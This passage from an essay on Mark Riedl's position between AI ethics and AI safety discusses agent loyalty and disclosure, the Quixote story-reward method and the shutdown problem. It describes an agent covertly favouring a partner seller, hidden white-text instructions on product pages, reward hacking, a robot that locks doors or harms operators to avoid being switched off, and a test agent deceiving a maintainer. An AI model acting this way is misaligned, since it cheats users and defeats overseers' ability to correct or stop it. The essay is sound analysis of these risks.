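Riedl's work with Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, comes closer to addressing the conflict between companies and users. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare AI shopping agents with human agents, such as someone who makes a purchase on a client's behalf. Companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai think this works reasonably well against agents that misread their instructions and users who want to do harm, but they argue that it leaves out loyalty and disclosure.

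The law requires a human agent to act only for the client's benefit. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has been helpful, since the item was within budget, and has done no noticeable harm, but the user has lost $25 and may never find out. Companies could easily arrange this, because they routinely add hidden instructions to the user's prompt. In its published rules of February 2025, OpenAI told models to prioritize the platform's instructions, then the developer's, then the user's.

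Riedl and Desai also count it as disloyal if the agent pays more because its training favors a seller who opposes animal cruelty. This is more debatable. The only exception to loyalty they state is for actions that break the law, but many harmful actions are legal, and a society might reasonably want its agents to avoid some of those too.

Disclosure protects the people and businesses an AI agent deals with. Some bots book restaurant tables to resell the reservations, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant has no one to charge. Riedl and Desai argue that an honest agent should reveal that it is an AI and whom it represents, so that the restaurant can decide whether to accept the booking.

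Riedl and Desai are less worried about agents that get out of control. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had imagined an agent that phones in a bomb threat because its user wants to get out of a boring class, but they call such fears speculative. An agent would have to get through a series of websites that each require a login or proof of payment, and a bank can often reverse a bad purchase. This argument resembles the objection that doom scenarios need too many things to go wrong together. It is persuasive for ordinary shopping, but less so for agents that break in, as some did during tests in 2026.

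Desai and Riedl (2025) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that people mostly invoke alignment to prevent "hypothetical harms to humanity writ large". "Hypothetical" doesn't mean impossible, but Desai and Riedl emphasize using alignment to make AI serve individual users. They also reject treating software as if it were a human agent, partly because that helps people who claim that AI is conscious or soon will be.

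Riedl and Desai rely largely on self-regulation to get companies to adopt loyalty and disclosure. Self-regulation can protect a company in court. eBay spent almost $20 million a year policing counterfeits, though no law required it to, and this helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweler Tiffany. But Tiffany knew about the counterfeits and could afford lawyers. A shopper who unknowingly overpays by $25 is unlikely to sue, so companies have less reason to protect her.

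The longer article also proposes that agents explain themselves so that users can correct or prevent mistakes. In the shopping example, that would help only if the explanation mentioned the deal with the seller. A *Frogger*-style rationale might instead mention the seller's good reviews, as a human shopper would. Loyalty training has a similar limit, because an agent can be loyal to its user only if it can tell which words are the user's. A seller could still hide "choose this one" on a product page in white text on a white background.

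## Is Riedl on the side of AI ethics or AI safety?

Riedl doesn't belong neatly to either side. He has worked on alignment, a central problem in AI safety, since at least 2016. But he usually studies it in game characters, shopping agents and robots that run errands. Several of the harms he posts about, such as misinformation, are also ones that AI ethics researchers stress.

### How the two fields differ

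Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis, with safety researchers concentrating on who controls future AI and ethicists on present effects such as bias, deepfakes and energy use. Häggström wants to drop the common labels "long-term" and "near-term" for these issues, because "long-term" makes the decisive breakthrough sound remote when many experts had come to expect it within years.

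AI ethics and AI safety both want AI to benefit society, so the hostility between them is surprising. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing until he learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this is exaggerated, and traces the conflict to competition for attention and resources. He had expected both sides to complain equally, but found that calls for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He admits that his own sympathies lie mostly with safety. One innocent explanation for the imbalance is that extinction warnings got the headlines in 2023, so the safety side had less reason to complain.

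### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Policymakers who spend time on rogue superintelligence have less time for present harms such as biased hiring software. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal, make this argument in detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 extinction statement. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people tend to worry about whatever others are worrying about. Rules written for one danger can also make another harder to address. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make the industry less transparent and help the largest companies keep their lead. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also puts present harms first, on the grounds that they are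 more urgent and researchers' resources are shrinking.

Some critics add that people raise the alarm to distract from what AI companies are doing now. Häggström calls this a conspiracy theory. Richards and colleagues don't believe it either, and think most of those who warn of extinction are sincere but haven't considered the side effects of their warnings.

The usual reply is that people can discuss both, as Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that concern about one danger from AI usually helps concern about the others. Häggström explains how that could happen. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction. If a scare moves 30 articles from present harms to extinction, only 50 are left on present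 harms. But if the scare doubles the total to 200, split evenly, present harms get 100 articles. The share on present harms falls from 80% to 50% in both cases, so someone who works on bias and watches the share would feel crowded out either way.

The evidence mostly favors the reply. Häggström describes a 2023 study by Grunewald in which several measures of the attention and resources given to AI ethics rose substantially after the warnings that spring. GPT-4 came out at about the same time, so the warnings may not have been the cause. In an experiment by Friedrich, also from 2023, people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

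The largest test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they varied how they presented the risks of AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Even after dramatic warnings, people stayed highly concerned about present problems and ranked them above catastrophic ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

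These experiments measured worry, and people can worry about two things at once. Participants didn't have to choose between them, as a foundation does when it has one grant left to give. So the claim that doom stories make the public forget present harms looks wrong, but the stories may still take money or legislators' time away from those harms. Grunewald's figures are evidence against that, though they cover less than a year.

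Häggström thinks the dispute depends even more on whether the risk is real. Whittaker, the president of Signal, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on addressing it is wasted, even if it would never have gone to AI ethics, but if the risk is real, the work might be worth doing even if it does some harm to AI ethics.

Riedl has made only part of the charge. He complained in 2026 that AI companies were joining a "hype train", and he and Desai note in their longer article that people mostly invoke alignment against hypothetical harms to humanity. That remark is the closest he comes to arguing about priorities. Others claim that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, or that companies use it to mislead regulators, but Riedl says neither in any known post or paper. His approval of Heaven's 2023 article, which quoted Whittaker, doesn't show that he agrees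 with her.

### Teaching an agent with stories

In February 2016 Riedl and Brent Harrison, also at Georgia Tech, presented Quixote, a system that teaches an agent how to behave by rewarding it for acting like the protagonist of a story. In their paper's abstract, they describe an aim safety researchers would recognize, ensuring that an artificial general intelligence cannot harm people, intentionally or not.

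Quixote relies on Scheherazade, an earlier system of Riedl's. Riedl's team asked many people online to describe the same everyday event, such as eating at a restaurant. Scheherazade kept the steps that most accounts shared and dropped the rest, which were either irrelevant details or attempts to fool the system. It arranged the remaining steps in a plot graph, a map of which events normally follow which. According to Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Quixote then turns the graph into rewards and punishments, and the agent learns from them by trial and error in simulation.

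Riedl's example was a robot that has to fetch a prescription quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for bringing the drug home and loses 1 point for every step it takes. Stealing takes three steps (walk in, take the drug, walk out) and scores 7. Buying takes five (walk in, wait in line, ask the pharmacist, pay, walk out) and scores 5, so the robot learns to steal. If the robot also earns 2 points for every step that appears in people's stories about pharmacies, buying scores 15 because all five of its steps appear in them. Stealing scores 11 because only walking in and walking out appear, so the robot learns to buy the drug instead.

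The robot hasn't learned that stealing is wrong. Riedl said that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal", as quoted in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, a 2016 discussion on the forum LessWrong. In the example, if a long line takes away 5 more points, the score for buying drops to 10 and the robot steals again. A designer can make the story rewards larger, but has to guess how large they need to be in untested situations. Riedl called the technique a "primitive first step" toward general moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

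Relying on what most storytellers agree about also causes a problem closer to AI ethics. It filters out eccentrics and pranksters but keeps any prejudice that most storytellers share. In 2017, Riedl answered that robots should learn from the stories of the culture they serve, including differences between city and countryside. That helps when cultures disagree, but not when a culture treats some of its own members badly.

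Later work in this line used a children's comic, *Goofus and Gallant*, in which one boy behaves badly and the other well. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) starts from the view that value alignment is among the most important tasks in AI research, and concedes that the comic teaches specifically American values. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) cites a research agenda for aligning superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organizations most worried about human extinction. This research clearly draws on ideas from people who fear that outcome, though citing them doesn't imply agreement.

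### The off switch

Riedl came closest to the extinction argument in *Creative AI with Mark Riedl & Scientists Support a Nuclear Ban* (2017), a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter six years later. The interviewer asked about the "big red button" problem, the possibility that a robot will learn to stop people from switching it off.

Robots of the kind Riedl described learn by collecting rewards, and a robot that is off collects none. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel, has 50 parcels left, and faces a 10% chance that an operator will switch it off before it starts. It will earn 45 points on average. If it can lock the control room door in the time it takes to deliver two parcels, it will earn 48. The robot only has to learn that locking the door leads to a higher score, which it can do without understanding what an operator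 is. Riedl mentioned locked doors himself, and said a robot might also build a wall, or pin down or even harm the operator.

Riedl said it was theoretically possible that robots would one day learn to resist being shut down, and that this was "ultimately going to be an important problem". He reasoned that robots will always make mistakes, such as when a sensor fails or they miss a cue, and somebody has to be able to stop them before they hurt anyone. He therefore wanted people to stay in the loop, even with robots that had learned ethics from stories. His own team was working on a way to keep a robot from learning to resist shutdown.

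The interviewer brought up the German airliner whose pilot flew it into a mountain, and asked what should happen when the human is the one doing harm. Riedl said his research assumed that humans have final authority, but he called it a gray area whether an AI should ever overrule a person. The assumption is easier to defend for a factory robot than for a very powerful system, because whoever controls the switch of such a system also controls what it does.

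Riedl's robot with a reason to guard its switch is a simple case of instrumental convergence, the second step in the extinction argument. But he was describing a much smaller danger, a faulty machine injuring people nearby, and he made no forecast about superintelligence. The interview doesn't establish what he thought nine years later, although his 2024 remark that deceptive AI agents were inevitable suggests that he was still worried about control.

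He has also used the word "safety" in a way that sounds more like AI ethics. In *AMA with Mark Riedl*, a session with the games company Hidden Door, apparently from 2022, he said that he worked on AI safety and that people who talk about safety and ethics are really talking about bias, such as racist or misogynist output. He was answering a question about games, so this is unlikely to be his definition of the whole field. But in the same session he explained that developers avoided language models because nobody could be sure what a model would say. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, made a similar observation in 2022 to argue that the two camps should join forces, because companies that can't control their models can't prevent racist output now or something much worse later.

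### Two firmer skeptics

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, dismisses the existential threat from AI outright. Georgia Tech summarized his research in January 2026 under the title *All-Powerful AI Isn’t an Existential Threat*. Some of his reasoning resembles Riedl's. He objects that nobody agrees on what artificial general intelligence means, and he discusses an AI that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting points instead of winning the race. Mueller blames the badly designed rewards rather than a machine with a will of its own, and Riedl's thieving robot fails for the same reason.

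Mueller and Riedl differ over how easily people can repair such failures. Mueller says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. That is true of the boat, but Riedl argued in 2017 that a capable enough robot might keep the programmer away. Riedl and Desai also consider it impractical, and perhaps impossible, to list every constraint on an agent in a complicated environment, so correcting one mistake may leave others that nobody has noticed.

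Mueller adds that an AI would need its own robots, electricity and infrastructure to escape human control. Häggström replies to this kind of argument that an AI could get people to act for it through deception and persuasion. An agent tried this on a software maintainer in the British tests of July 2026, after Mueller's paper came out, but failed. Mueller's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that AI could easily kill everyone than against the claim that people could lose control of it in smaller ways.

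Mueller also thinks computer scientists are often poor judges of technology's social effects. He would rather regulate each use of AI under the law that already covers it. Riedl is a computer scientist, but his work with Desai applies the existing law of human agents to AI shoppers, which is close to what Mueller recommends.

Richards and colleagues are more cautious than Mueller. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but not impossible. Besides their argument about checkpoints for intervention, they suggest that a superintelligence that needed people would have reason to preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. But a superintelligence could need people and still control them. For example, if it needed power stations, it would have a reason to keep their workers alive but no particular reason to obey them.

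They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets relatively little money because it is so improbable. In doing so, they assume that the risk from superintelligence is also improbable, which is what they need to prove. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from past impacts, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

They also claim, oddly, that prioritizing extinction risk may hurt work on present harms, but that prioritizing present harms doesn't hurt work on extinction risk. If attention is limited, prioritizing either one should take attention from the other. The claim makes more sense if work on present harms also reduces the larger risk, and they think some of it does, such as defenses against manipulation. They even support research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics, which describes Quixote well.

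Riedl has not published a comparable judgment about the risk of extinction. His comment "Not impossible. Not likely." resembles the view of Richards and colleagues, but he was talking about a single study of self-copying models. He has also said less than they have about which risks should be funded first. In 2017, he took the shutdown problem more seriously than Mueller does now.

### Riedl's exchanges with others

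Few of Riedl's exchanges with people who fear extinction are on record. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, discussed his work on Quixote, but he didn't take part. One suggested starting an AI on stories with a clear line between good and evil, and introducing moral complexity later. Another joked about what would happen when it read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how AI might escape control. The later research with *Goofus and Gallant* did start with simple moral tales, though nothing indicates that the idea came from the forum.

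There is no known record of a debate between Riedl and a leading proponent of extinction risk. LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who also doubt the risk, publicly debated Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, in June 2023 over whether it was real. Nobody is known to have pressed Riedl in the same way on how he reconciles his concern about shutdown and deception with his doubts about doom.

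In August 2026, however, Riedl complained that he had been attacked as a "shill" over a thread in which he doubted AI agents. The word normally means someone paid to promote a product, so it is a strange insult for someone expressing doubt about one. This is his own account, and it doesn't establish which camp, if either, his attackers belonged to.
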